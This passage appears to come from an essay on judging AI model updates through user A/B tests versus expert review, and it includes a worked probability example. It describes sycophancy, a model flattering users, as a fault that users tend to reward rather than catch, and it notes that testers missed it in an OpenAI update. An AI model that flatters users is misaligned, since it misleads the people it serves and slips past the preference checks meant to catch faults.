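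Much of this disagreement depends on whether users can see the fault. Suppose again that 5% of updates have a serious fault, and that users prefer 80% of sound updates to the old version. If the fault is visible, like Chinese characters in an English answer, perhaps 10% of faulty updates would still win the A/B test, so a win lowers the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 0.7%. If the fault is flattery, perhaps 90% of faulty updates would win, so a win raises the chance slightly, to 5.6%. A larger test wouldn't solve this problem, because it only makes the company more certain of what users prefer.

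If a company relied on experts alone, its staff would decide what is good for hundreds of millions of people, with nobody to tell them that an answer was useless or a server was broken. Experts also miss things, as OpenAI's testers did when they noticed the tone of the update but did not identify the sycophancy.

The two views are compatible if a company treats good and bad results from users differently. It can let bad results stop a release, because users are good at noticing many faults, without letting good results override an objection about something users cannot judge. OpenAI's 2025 promise to block launches despite good A/B results is close to this rule. The drawback is that a few worried testers can delay an update that millions of people would have liked, and the testers will sometimes be wrong.
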